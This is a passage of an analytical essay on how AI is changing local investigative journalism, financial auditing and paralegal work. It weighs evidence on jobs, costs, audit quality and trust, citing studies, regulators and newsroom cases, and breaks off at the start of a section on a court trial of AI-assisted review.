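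Before the layoffs, McClatchy executives had presented AI as a way to protect jobs. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* describes an earlier staff meeting where they said revenue had fallen by $34 million in a year. The company had 35 more reporter positions than a year before, and in April its AI tool had written four of its top five articles. But its sites were gaining fewer than 4 million new known users a month, down from 15 million, and digital subscriptions had begun to fall. Several journalists said the tool added to their work because they had to check and correct its writing.

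So far the evidence suggests that newsrooms are losing reporters more because of lost income than because AI has replaced their tasks. This is consistent with Zhao and Berman's finding that publishers had not cut editorial hiring faster than other hiring. Project Catalyst could change that conclusion. If McClatchy's income recovered but the posts stayed empty while AI agents did the work, replacement would become the better explanation.

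### Missing votes, leaked files and county minutes

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's state government, uses AI to find stories. Its Digital Democracy database, built in 2023, holds bills, votes, political donations and hearing transcripts, and covers all 120 state legislators. CalMatters' *About Digital Democracy* describes an AI tool that scans the database and suggests stories to reporters. CalMatters shares these suggestions with other newsrooms in the state, so a small paper can follow one up without paying for the search.

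In 2024 CalMatters and CBS News examined a California bill on fentanyl. CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* reports that more than 100 people testified, most of them in favour, and that 22 senators had signed on as co-authors. The bill died in committee because four Democratic senators did not vote, so nobody had to oppose it on the record. A database of a million votes cast since 2017 showed that Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time.

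Software can count missed votes, but California's public record gives them all the same code, as LAist explains. The record therefore doesn't show whether a senator was at the dentist or was quietly killing a bill. Ryan Sabalow, the CalMatters reporter who works with the database, said in the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* that journalists still need sources and knowledge of what happens behind the scenes.

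According to The Almanac, Sabalow's 2025 stories showed that lawmakers had set aside hundreds of millions of dollars for questionable local projects during a budget shortfall, and that one lawmaker had misled the public for decades about his record as a police officer. Sabalow also found that lawmakers were still dodging difficult votes a year after the first investigation, although some promised to do better. AI had made the dodged votes easier to expose, but it could not ensure that voters or party leaders would punish lawmakers for them.

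The Associated Press won the 2026 Pulitzer for international reporting (Peltz, 2026, *Washington Post, AP, Reuters and Minnesota Star Tribune among Pulitzer winners*). Its investigation found that American technology companies had helped design and build China's surveillance system. Reporters used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*, but the search depended on someone having taken the risk of leaking them.

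The New York Times used AI much later in the process, when it investigated how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had treated cryptocurrency companies since 2017. Its reporters collected more than 10,000 files, including records of over 700 federal lawsuits, and spent months reading and sorting them by hand. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 only afterwards, to check their categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026普利策奖5个获奖和3个入围项目披露使用AI创新高* (2026). The Times reported that the agency had eased off most of the crypto cases that were open when Donald Trump returned to office. AI probably made the investigation more accurate but did little to reduce its cost.

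After floods killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas, in July 2025, The Wall Street Journal collected every agenda, set of minutes and transcript on the county government's website. An internal AI tool summarised each page, and reporters used it with other software to find earlier discussions of flooding. The county had considered a flood warning system years before but never installed one. A reporter at those meetings might have written about it in time, and software could have flagged it if anyone had been running it on a rural county's minutes before the disaster.

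These examples show that AI can help good reporters, but most come from large newsrooms and all come from stories that succeeded. They provide no evidence that AI has increased the total number of investigations. To test this, researchers would need to compare the number of investigations, including failed ones, at newsrooms that adopted these tools and at similar newsrooms that did not.

### The road contract, task by task

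Suppose the reporter on the invented newspaper suspects that a road contract went to the mayor's brother-in-law at an inflated price. Her investigation has seven main tasks.

| Task | What AI does well | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | Compares all the town's contracts and flags odd prices | Winning the trust of a clerk who is afraid to talk |
| Records request | Drafts the request and an appeal | Going to court if the town refuses |
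| Document reading | Sorts and summarises thousands of pages | Checking the pages on which the story depends |
| Sources | Finds former employees and losing bidders | Meeting them and protecting their names |
| Confrontation | Lists every claim the mayor should answer | Pressing him for an answer |
| Legal review | Finds claims with no evidence behind them | Advising the paper on whether to risk a lawsuit |
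| Publication | Prepares charts, translations and drafts | Answering for the story when the mayor denies it |

Most of the tasks in the last column are hard for AI because they depend on who does them, so a more capable model would not necessarily help. A clerk who could lose her job for being a source wants to know who will see her name. Shield laws in most US states let reporters refuse to identify a source in court, at least in some cases. It is much less clear that such a law would protect what she typed into a chatbot, and the company running it might have its own copy.

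A mayor can ignore a reporter as easily as a program, but if his voters read the paper, a line saying he refused to answer may hurt him politically. Asking him also protects the paper, because he may produce a document that shows the story is wrong. If the paper publishes a false accusation, he can sue it whether a person or a program wrote the sentence, so someone at the paper has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

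AI may still take over some of the interviewing. A program could phone forty losing bidders in an afternoon and ask what price they had offered. A few might talk to it more freely than to a journalist, though a frightened clerk seems less likely to.

Faster reading shortens only part of an investigation, because reporters must still do the other work themselves. If a reporter spends ten weeks on documents and ten on everything else, software that reads ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 weeks to 11. She can then finish nearly twice as many investigations in the same time.

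### What an investigation costs and what it returns

James Hamilton, a Stanford economist who studies the news media, estimated the costs and benefits of several investigations in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). In one, from 2008, the News & Observer of Raleigh, North Carolina, found that the state's probation service had lost track of many offenders and that hundreds of people had committed killings while on probation. The state then reformed the service.

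Hamilton estimated that the series cost $216,500. He also estimated that the first-year benefits of the reforms exceeded their cost to the state by $62.1 million, mainly because fewer people on probation killed someone. That is a net benefit of $287 for every dollar the newspaper spent.

The estimate depends on how much of the fall in killings the reforms caused, whether the state would have acted without the series, and the value assigned to a life. Hamilton also chose an investigation that succeeded. But even if only a tenth of the benefit was due to the newspaper, the return would still be about $29 per dollar.

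To see what AI might change, suppose that $90,000 of the cost was spent on reading and sorting records, that software cuts this to $18,000, and that the series brought in 200 subscribers who each paid $200. Hamilton did not break down the costs this way, and the subscribers are invented.

| | By hand | With AI | If reading were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the series | $216,500 | $144,500 | $126,500 |
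| Income from new subscribers | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Publisher's loss | $176,500 | $104,500 | $86,500 |
| Public benefit per dollar spent | $287 | $430 | $491 |

AI makes the investigation better value for North Carolina, but the publisher still loses more than $100,000 on it. An owner interested only in profit would not commission the series even if reading the documents cost nothing, because sources, lawyers and writing cost far more than the subscribers bring in. The publisher receives $40,000 of the $62.1 million benefit, or about six cents of every $100.

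By lowering costs, AI can increase scrutiny at a newsroom that has a fixed budget for investigations and wants to do as many as it can, though the same software can add none at another newsroom. With $1 million, the first newsroom could pay for four such series done by hand, with some money left over, or almost seven done with AI. This is roughly the position of a nonprofit such as CalMatters, whose donors pay for reporting because they want it done, and perhaps of a family that owns a paper and cares about its reputation.

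Some cheap stories could also become profitable. If a story costs $9,000, mostly for reading, and brings in $4,000, software that cuts the cost to $3,000 makes it worth doing. These will tend to be stories written almost entirely from public records, such as a ranking of city managers by salary. Software also makes it cheaper to find out that a suspicion is wrong. Hamilton expected better data and algorithms to reduce the cost of finding stories.

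Someone other than subscribers has to cover the loss on an investigation like the one in Raleigh, and small subsidies may not be enough. Tofel notes that McClatchy cut at least 18 newsroom jobs in California even though the state legislature had passed a tax credit worth about $325,000 a year to the company if it kept them. That is about $18,000 a job, well below the cost of a journalist. The governor had not yet signed the bill, so the cuts are not a complete test of the policy.

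### Errors and readers' trust

Nearly one in ten American newspaper articles contains some AI-generated text, and small-town papers use it most, according to an analysis summarised by Wolsky in *Inside the quiet takeover of local journalism by AI*. Another analysis estimated that AI-made articles were up to 20% of the total at the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so both figures are rough.

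The best-known error is probably a summer reading list that the Chicago Sun-Times published in May 2025. A freelancer had used AI to write it, and most of the books on it did not exist. McClatchy's errors have been less dramatic. Union members at its Washington papers reviewed dozens of AI-made lists and found mistakes in many, according to The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back*. One list confused the city of Ruston with Point Ruston, a waterfront development. Other lists credited the Tri-City Herald with material that came from local organisations' publicity guides.

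The union was campaigning against the tool when it did this review, and it did not compare the lists with articles written by people, who also get place names wrong. The false credits are more worrying because they present publicity as a newsroom's work, which blurs the difference between checking an organisation's claims and repeating them.

Even an accurate article can be of little use. A reporter at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania wrote that a military museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. McClatchy's tool later turned this into an article for people planning a Memorial Day visit, which told them the museum was closed.

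In *The Medill Survey 2026*, Edgerly and Franklin (2026) asked 1,223 adults in the Chicago area about AI in the news and found deep scepticism about any use beyond checking spelling and grammar. Many were uncomfortable even with AI summaries, the main output of McClatchy's tool.

Survey answers may not predict what people read, since McClatchy's AI articles were among its most popular in April. But the company had been putting reporters' names on such articles, so many readers may not have known how they were made. Clicks are also a poor measure of trust, because someone can open an article from a search page without paying for the newspaper. McClatchy's subscriptions fell while it was publishing these articles, though they could easily have fallen for other reasons.

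Poynter regards disclosure as crucial to readers' trust, citing its own data and data from the University of Minnesota. But publishers have an incentive not to disclose AI use, because sceptical readers say they do not want it. In the spring, reporters at several McClatchy papers refused to let the company put their names on AI-made versions of their stories. Many of the papers responded by using editors' names and adding a note about AI.

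None of this research measures whether readers distrust an investigation because AI helped with the documents. The Medill respondents may have been thinking of machine-written articles, and a reader could reasonably object to those but welcome a program that searches 10,000 court files. Still, one use may affect trust in the other when both appear in the same newspaper. A mayor accused of inflating a road contract could point to last week's invented book list and suggest that AI made up the contract figures too, instead of disproving them.

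## Financial auditing

The law requires listed companies and most other large companies to buy an audit. An audit firm, unlike a newspaper, could therefore keep all its income even as AI changed the size of its staff and the quality of its audits.

### How an audit works and who pays for it

An auditor starts by asking where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. A supermarket chain might overstate the stock in its warehouses, while a software company might count next year's sales as this year's. She then tests those areas, for example by counting stock, asking banks to confirm balances, or picking a sample of invoices and looking for the matching delivery notes. Finally, her firm gives an opinion on the accounts. A clean opinion means the firm has reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, that the accounts contain no error large enough to mislead investors. A firm that cannot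 get enough evidence may disclaim an opinion, meaning it gives none.

Auditing standards also require professional scepticism, a questioning attitude towards what managers say. This is hard to maintain because auditors spend weeks among the client's staff, and most of what the staff tell them is true.

Software can check every transaction instead of a sample. Suppose a wholesaler issues 20,000 invoices a year and 40 of them are false. A random sample of 60 has only an 11% chance of containing a false one, although auditors can improve their chances by picking invoices that are very large or look odd. If a program reads all 20,000 and flags 300, including 30 of the false ones, an auditor who checks each of the 300 separately is almost certain to uncover the fraud. But if the finance director tells her that the flagged invoices look strange because of a new billing system, and she believes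 him, she will dismiss all 30 false ones at once.

A company pays for its own audit, and its directors choose the audit firm, usually with the shareholders' formal approval. Shareholders and lenders see little of the work, and a clean opinion reads much the same after a careless audit as after a thorough one. If software makes audits cheaper, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the firm had spent the savings on extra testing. But fear of lawsuits, fines and disgrace pushes firms to be careful. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed a huge fraud.

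### Restatements and junior jobs before ChatGPT

The best-known study of AI in auditing covers the decade before generative AI. Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk (2022) collected the CVs of more than 310,000 people at 36 large US audit firms. They counted people as AI workers if their job descriptions, patents or awards involved skills such as machine learning. AI workers made up 0.08% of staff in 2010 and 0.37% in 2019, and many of them worked in a few central offices. The firms used AI to look for unusual transactions, match orders to invoices and read contracts.

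Fedyk and colleagues compared firms whose share of AI workers had grown quickly with firms where it had grown slowly. Their main measure of quality was restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had approved. A one-standard-deviation difference in AI hiring was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement. Their method measures changes in probability, so this probably means five percentage points. About 14% of the accounts were later restated, so that share would fall to about 9%, or only to 13.3% if the 5.0% is a relative reduction.

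Either way, the difference involved very few people. One standard deviation was 0.07% of staff, or seven more AI workers at a firm of 10,000. They could have a large effect if they built a tool that thousands of auditors used, but hiring them could also be a sign that the firm was improving in other ways. Fedyk and colleagues tested for this and found that hiring people with general software or data skills did not explain the result. The clients' own AI hiring also made almost no difference. The effect was larger for older clients, which tend to have more data.

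Although the study covers thousands of accounts, it effectively compares only 36 firms, because all of a firm's clients have the same AI figure in a given year. Fedyk and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each client were a separate case, so the margins are probably too narrow. Mistakes lead to restatements only if somebody finds them, often the same auditor a year later, so a firm that stopped noticing errors would also have few restatements. However, restatements involving the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became rarer too, and inattentive auditors are a less likely explanation for that decline.

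Firms that hired more AI workers had 3.6% fewer accountants after three years, and 7.1% fewer after four, than would otherwise be expected. Among juniors the differences were 5.7% and 11.8%, while the numbers of managers and partners did not change significantly. One partner told the researchers that an average auditor now handled up to ten clients, compared with three a decade earlier.

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, found the opposite effect on jobs. They used 407,000 CVs from 648 audit offices and a difference-in-differences method, comparing offices before and after they hired an AI worker with offices that had none. The number of auditor jobs rose by 4.3%, mainly at junior and middle levels. They also object that Fedyk and colleagues measured job growth, which can slow without the total falling. Fedyk and colleagues' result also appears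 to weaken unless the calculation controls for both a firm's size and whether it is one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

However, partners in both studies said that firms develop their AI tools centrally, so the offices without AI workers in Law and Shen's comparison may use the same software as the offices with them. The offices that hired AI workers may also simply have been the ones that were growing. Law and Shen tried to rule this out by using the local supply of AI specialists to predict which offices would hire them, but a city with many AI specialists probably also has many growing companies that need auditors.

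Both studies found that audits improved. Law and Shen found fewer serious restatements at offices with AI workers, and more accurate opinions on whether clients could stay in business and whether their financial controls worked. They also cite research by Christ and colleagues in which drones and counting software cut the time for a stock count from 681 hours to 19. The tools of the 2010s therefore probably helped auditors, but the effect of these tools on the number of jobs remains unsettled.

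By 2019, clients' pressure for a share of the savings from AI had done little to lower audit fees. Almost every partner whom Fedyk and colleagues interviewed said that clients expected lower fees as the technology improved. Typical growth in AI hiring was associated with fees 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three. The average audit in their data cost $2.63 million, so these reductions come to about $24,000 and $55,000. Law and Shen found no fall in fees, which partners in their study attributed to the cost of the technology, the demands of auditing standards and higher pay.

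### Hiring and redundancies since 2025

Recent news from the Big Four concerns a more capable kind of AI and is harder to interpret. *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development* (Mousicos, 2025) linked PwC's smaller UK graduate intake to AI. A year later, Marco Amitrano, the head of PwC UK, denied that AI was reducing the number of young people his firm hired. He blamed economic instability and low investment, and expected junior hiring to "push back up" across professional services, according to *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026). PwC UK hired about 1,300 entry-level recruits in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025, but had not yet settled its numbers for 2027.

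Paul Griggs, the head of PwC in the United States, gave a different account. He said that his firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). The two men run separate businesses, so both may be right. Both also have reasons to choose their words carefully, since PwC wants good graduates to apply and clients to believe that it is advanced in its use of AI.

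The largest cuts in British auditing affected staff with some experience. In March 2026 KPMG planned to cut about 440 assistant managers from its audit business and 120 people from its advisory business. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Revealed*, counted about 600 mid-level audit jobs at risk that year across KPMG, Deloitte and PwC, but did not include EY. Fedyk and colleagues found a different pattern, in which the losses fell on junior staff.

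Ward-Brennan gives a simpler explanation. These firms normally lose 15% to 20% of their staff every year, and they plan their recruitment around that. When other employers stopped hiring, people stayed. An audit business with 5,000 staff would expect 750 to 1,000 to resign in a year. If only 500 do, it has 250 to 500 more people than it planned for, even if software has replaced nobody. AI may still have influenced how many jobs the firms decided they needed.

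The slump in consulting is a weaker explanation for cuts in auditing, because companies can postpone advice but must still buy an audit. It can still lead to audit cuts if a firm that earns less from consulting reduces spending everywhere. The slump also makes the hiring totals hard to interpret. PwC's 1,300 recruits presumably include future consultants and tax advisers, so the total could stay level while the number of new auditors changed.

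Large audit firms also send routine work to offices in countries with lower wages, such as India. A trainee in Leeds loses the work of matching invoices to deliveries whether it goes to a program or to a colleague in Kolkata, so British hiring figures do not show whether automation or offshoring is responsible. The number of junior hours per audit across all countries would be a better measure, because automation would reduce it and offshoring would leave it about the same. Without that measure, the fairest reading is that AI has contributed to smaller graduate intakes by an unknown amount and is not the main reason for the redundancies of 2026.

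### The entry-level employment study

"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study that three Stanford researchers first released in August 2025, provides broader evidence on young workers. It uses records from ADP, a company that processes wages for US employers. The latest results are in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). In June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

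The 19% is the gap between employment of these young workers and employment in less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. After November 2022, the young workers' employment fell by about 11%, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. If both groups began with 100 jobs, they now have 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Most of the gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

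Some critics think rising interest rates are a better explanation, since they led many employers to cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher rates do not explain why the decline fell so heavily on entry-level workers in exposed jobs. The gap also kept widening well after rates had peaked.

Timing is a problem for their own explanation too. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, so any decline earlier in 2022 must have had another cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI. They add that the gap shrinks when they account for education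 and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe the gap but do not claim to have measured how much of it AI caused. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the figures every month, according to its *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

The study covers the whole economy, so it is only indirect evidence about auditors. One of its newer findings is that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on written, standardised knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. Auditing needs both kinds of knowledge. Trainees can learn accounting rules from a textbook, but they learn to recognise evasive answers by questioning many managers. If firms need fewer people for their textbook knowledge, fewer will stay long enough to learn from practice.

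### Who becomes a sceptical senior auditor

Smaller intakes need not leave the Big Four short of partners. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the firms train thousands of graduates every year, expecting many to leave, partly because a former trainee may one day run a company that becomes a client. A firm that needs eight partners from each intake of 100 trainees could still find them in an intake of 70. A shortage would probably appear first at employers that hire people trained by the Big Four, such as smaller audit firms, regulators and companies' own finance departments. Those departments prepare the accounts that auditors check, and their staff are often best placed to notice fraud from inside.

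For the Big Four, what trainees learn may matter more than how many trainees there are. A trainee who only reviews software output sees the invoices that the program flagged but few of those it missed, so she may become good at dismissing false alarms without learning what the program overlooks.

However, the traditional training has not reliably produced sceptics either. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, collects the reasons that firms give for weak audits, and its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) lists insufficient challenge and scepticism among the common ones. Auditors relied too much on the previous year's work, paid too little attention to areas that seemed routine, or favoured evidence that fitted what they already believed. The senior auditors on this work had trained before generative AI existed, and several years of matching invoices had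 not stopped them making these mistakes.

Firms could teach scepticism more directly. Trainees could work through the records of past frauds, or review accounts in which their managers have hidden false invoices, and the firm could count how many they find. Most auditors seldom encounter a large fraud, so these exercises would serve a similar purpose to flight simulators, which airlines use because real engine failures are too rare for pilots to learn from.

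The obstacle to training auditors on simulated frauds is money. When trainees matched real invoices, clients paid for the hours in which they learned, much as classified advertising paid for council reporters. If a program does the matching, that cross-subsidy disappears, and the firm would have to pay for the simulations itself.

Audit employers changed what they asked of recruits before generative AI. Law and Shen examined 34,839 job advertisements and found that offices with AI workers asked more often for general abilities such as reasoning and dealing with customers. All of the Big Four have recently changed their graduate training or are doing so now. The FRC has also started Audit Qualification 2030 and Beyond, a project with the professional bodies to keep the routes into the profession relevant. These changes are too recent to have produced any senior auditors.

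### What regulators know about AI and audit quality

In 2024 the FRC asked the six largest UK audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of them formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly monitored how many teams used a tool, typically to buy the right number of licences. The firms formally tested new tools before releasing them, but some had never put their older tools through this process. Auditors were already using AI tools to look for unusual transactions, but the firms had not yet changed their checks, even though they knew the checks might miss risks from AI.

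The firms gave their answers in mid-2024 and may have improved since. Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, said that assessing AI's impact on quality was "a subjective matter", according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). She added that KPMG monitored the adoption of its tools carefully and was close to giving every auditor AI to use on every audit. Adoption is easy to measure, but it is not evidence of quality, since auditors could use a bad tool every day. A firm could measure part of the effect on quality by planting errors in a copy of an old client's records and comparing how many its teams find with and without the tool.

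The FRC's inspections show no sign that British audits have become worse as AI has spread. Of the 116 audits it inspected in 2025/26, 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. The number that needed significant improvements fell from ten to three. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each had good results on at least 89% of their inspected audits for the second year running, compared with 50% at BDO, a smaller rival. These totals do not separate audits that relied heavily on AI from the rest, and better management at the firms could explain the improvement just as well.

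The most common problems involved judgement. FRC inspectors found problems in 49% of the audits where they examined impairment, which occurs when an asset such as a factory or an acquired business is worth less than its value in the accounts. Assessing impairment depends on forecasts, and auditors often did too little to challenge managers' assumptions. A program that reads every invoice does not help with an optimistic forecast, but a language model could compare it with the company's earlier forecasts and its rivals' forecasts. Inspectors also found problems in 24% of the audits where they examined revenue, up from 19%, even though firms have used data analysis on revenue for years.

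The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and on AI agents. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* explains that auditors must judge how much checking a tool needs based on what it does, such as summarising board minutes or reviewing contracts to test revenue. Firms remain accountable for the quality of an audit whichever tools they use, so a partner cannot blame the software for a fraud she missed.

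In November 2026 the FRC also published guidance on independence (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). It warned firms not to exaggerate what their AI can do in order to sell more services to companies they audit (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*). Software that checks every transaction for errors may also reveal which suppliers charge too much, and a client would gladly pay for that information. But an auditor who sells such advice may later have to check its results, and has more to lose by annoying the managers who buy it. The US companies in Fedyk and colleagues' data already paid their auditors an average of $0.64 million for other services, about a quarter of what they paid for the audit.

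The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron fraud to inspect the audits of listed companies. Its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support an opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The board often picks risky audits, so these rates overstate the problem across all companies. In July 2024, its staff reported that firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research, but that report is too old to be a guide to current practice.

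The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can inspect audit firms' work, set standards and impose fines, but its position has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to move its duties to the SEC, and the plan failed only because it did not meet the Senate's rules for budget bills. The SEC then approved a budget of about $362 million for the board for 2026, roughly 9% less than the year before. If the cut leads to fewer inspections, outsiders will know less about audit quality just as firms change how they audit.

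### English councils after the Audit Commission

The breakdown of council audits in England, which AI did not cause, shows what can happen when the law requires an audit and too few auditors can do it. A public body, the Audit Commission, used to appoint the councils' auditors and employed many of them. The government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the commission, transferred its audit staff to private firms in 2012 and closed it in 2015. Private firms then did the audits for much lower fees. In 2020 a review for the government by Tony Redmond, a former council treasurer, concluded that fees were at least 25% too low for the work the rules required. Only about a hundred people were qualified to lead these audits.

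Auditors finished 45% of the audits for 2019–20 on time, 9% of those for the following year and 1% of those for 2022–23. By the end of September 2023, 918 audits were overdue. The end of the commission was one reason. Another was that regulators, after several corporate scandals, demanded more work on property valuations, including those of council buildings that nobody planned to sell. The pandemic also caused delays, and many councils had cut the finance staff who prepared their accounts. Software might have helped with some of the extra checking, but an experienced auditor would still have had to sign the opinion.

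Several councils got into severe financial trouble during these years. Woking, a town south-west of London, borrowed heavily to invest in property and in June 2023 announced a deficit of £1.2 billion, 75 times its core funding of £16 million for the year. Thurrock, in Essex, put hundreds of millions of pounds into solar farms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom, began reporting on those deals in 2020, more than two years before the council declared that it could not balance its budget. In Croydon, in south London, the auditor did issue a public warning. Grant Thornton published a highly critical report in October 2020, about three weeks before the council made the same declaration.

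Councillors who receive an auditor's warning three years late cannot use it when they vote on the next loan. Late audits did not cause these councils to borrow, however, and timely ones might not have stopped them. In a place that has also lost its local reporter, residents may have no independent source of information about the council's finances.

The worst delays came about eight years after the commission closed. If hiring fewer trainees harms company audits after a similar lag, the damage would appear in the 2030s, so good inspection results in 2026 are little evidence against such harm.

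To clear the backlog, the government set a deadline of December 13, 2024 for all accounts up to 2022–23. Auditors who could not finish in time disclaimed their opinions on several hundred sets of accounts. This ended the backlog, but nobody had fully checked those accounts. The next auditor had no reliable opening figures, so some councils may need several years to get back to a clean opinion. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, also disclaimed its opinion on the combined accounts of the UK public sector for 2022–23, mainly because so many councils' figures were missing or unaudited. It had never done so before.

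Fees rose by about 150% in the contracts that began with the 2023–24 accounts, and in December 2024 the government announced a new public body, the Local Audit Office, to oversee the system. Firms may take on more council work now that fees are higher, but they will need to train many of the people to do it.

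## Paralegal research and lawsuits against powerful defendants

A company can refuse a reporter's request for its internal e-mails, but in a lawsuit a judge can order it to hand them over. Discovery, the process that produces the files paralegals read, is especially broad in the United States, where companies often have to give the other side documents that damage their case.

The public mostly sees only the discovery documents that lawyers attach to their court filings or show to a jury. Judges often let companies keep the rest confidential, and many settlements require silence.

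### The tobacco industry's files

In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive. That August, the state of Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry over the cost of treating smokers. The companies eventually handed over about 35 million pages. At half a minute per page, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 146 years to read them all. The state's lawyers therefore fought for the companies' own indexes of their files and used them to choose what to read. The judge also released about 39,000 documents the companies had tried to withhold as confidential legal advice.

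The files showed that people inside the companies had regarded nicotine as addictive for decades, and that R.J. Reynolds had discussed in the 1970s how to attract smokers as young as 14. The companies settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion. They also had to give the public access to their document collections, which researchers still use.

Some of the most damaging papers came from a leak. In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired a paralegal named Merrell Williams to sort documents for Brown & Williamson, another tobacco company. He secretly copied thousands of pages, which reached reporters and Congress in 1994. One was a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". If software had sorted the files, fewer people would have seen that memo, and perhaps nobody would have copied it. Cheaper document review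 helps people who sue a company, but it also lets the company examine its own secrets with fewer people seeing them.

### Paralegal jobs and law-firm cuts

The United States had 376,200 paralegals and legal assistants in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. The bureau expects that number to grow by only 600 by 2034, partly because AI makes research and drafting faster. A year earlier, in *AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, it projected growth of 1.2% over ten years. It still expects about 39,300 openings a year as people retire or change occupation, so newcomers could find work.

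The bureau's latest *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that employment across all legal occupations will grow 2.9% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3.5% for all jobs. These figures are weak evidence about AI because the bureau assumes technology will advance about as fast as in the past and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*). If AI keeps improving as quickly as it has lately, the projections could easily be too high.

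Recent counts show paralegal employment flat or rising. The bureau's survey of employers found 367,220 paralegals in May 2024 and 392,880 a year later, a rise of 7%, according to two websites that republish its data (bls-wages.pages.dev's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants salary* and Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*). Over the same year, total employment in 18 occupations that the bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% (Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026)). The 7% figure is uncertain because the survey pools several years of responses and measures yearly changes poorly. A separate survey of households shows almost no change in the number of full-time paralegals, from 380,000 in 2024 to 378,000 in 2025 (FRED's *Employed full time*).

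None of these counts covers 2026. The broader legal sector added 5,100 jobs in June 2026, the most in over two years (Law360's *Legal Sector Jobs Spike With Work 'Churning Right Along'*), and another 600 in August, its fifth monthly rise in a row (Law360's *Legal Sector Hiring Grows For 5th Month, But At Slower Pace*). Those totals include everyone from partners to receptionists, so paralegal jobs could have fallen even as the totals rose.

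The worst figure comes from the British recruitment trade, where The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60% since 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing. AI would explain this pattern, but so would other factors. Vacancies across the British economy fell by roughly a third over the same period. Vacancies also fall when people stay in their jobs, as they did at the large audit firms, and a firm with plenty of young solicitors may give them work that paralegals used to do.

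The job cuts that law firms have announced mostly affect staff other than paralegals. Winter (2026) reported in *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff* that the firm planned the cut in July 2026, after Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP had cut business services. These are departments such as finance, marketing and personnel, which do not read documents for lawsuits. Clifford Chance named AI as a reason for its London cuts in late 2025, but it also cited lower demand for some roles and the transfer of work to cheaper offices abroad.

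LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that Cooley, an American firm with more than a thousand lawyers, was recruiting for 14 technology positions as it built a business called Cooley AI. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in exposed occupations makes it plausible that engineers are replacing junior lawyers, but the evidence from law firms alone, including Cooley's hiring, does not establish it.

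### Trials of AI in legal work

The most informative trial, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), tested a check on companies that sue poor people. It studied cases brought in Los Angeles by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Only 6% of defendants in the county's debt-collection cases respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, and the only person who checks the claim may be a court employee with about four minutes to do it.

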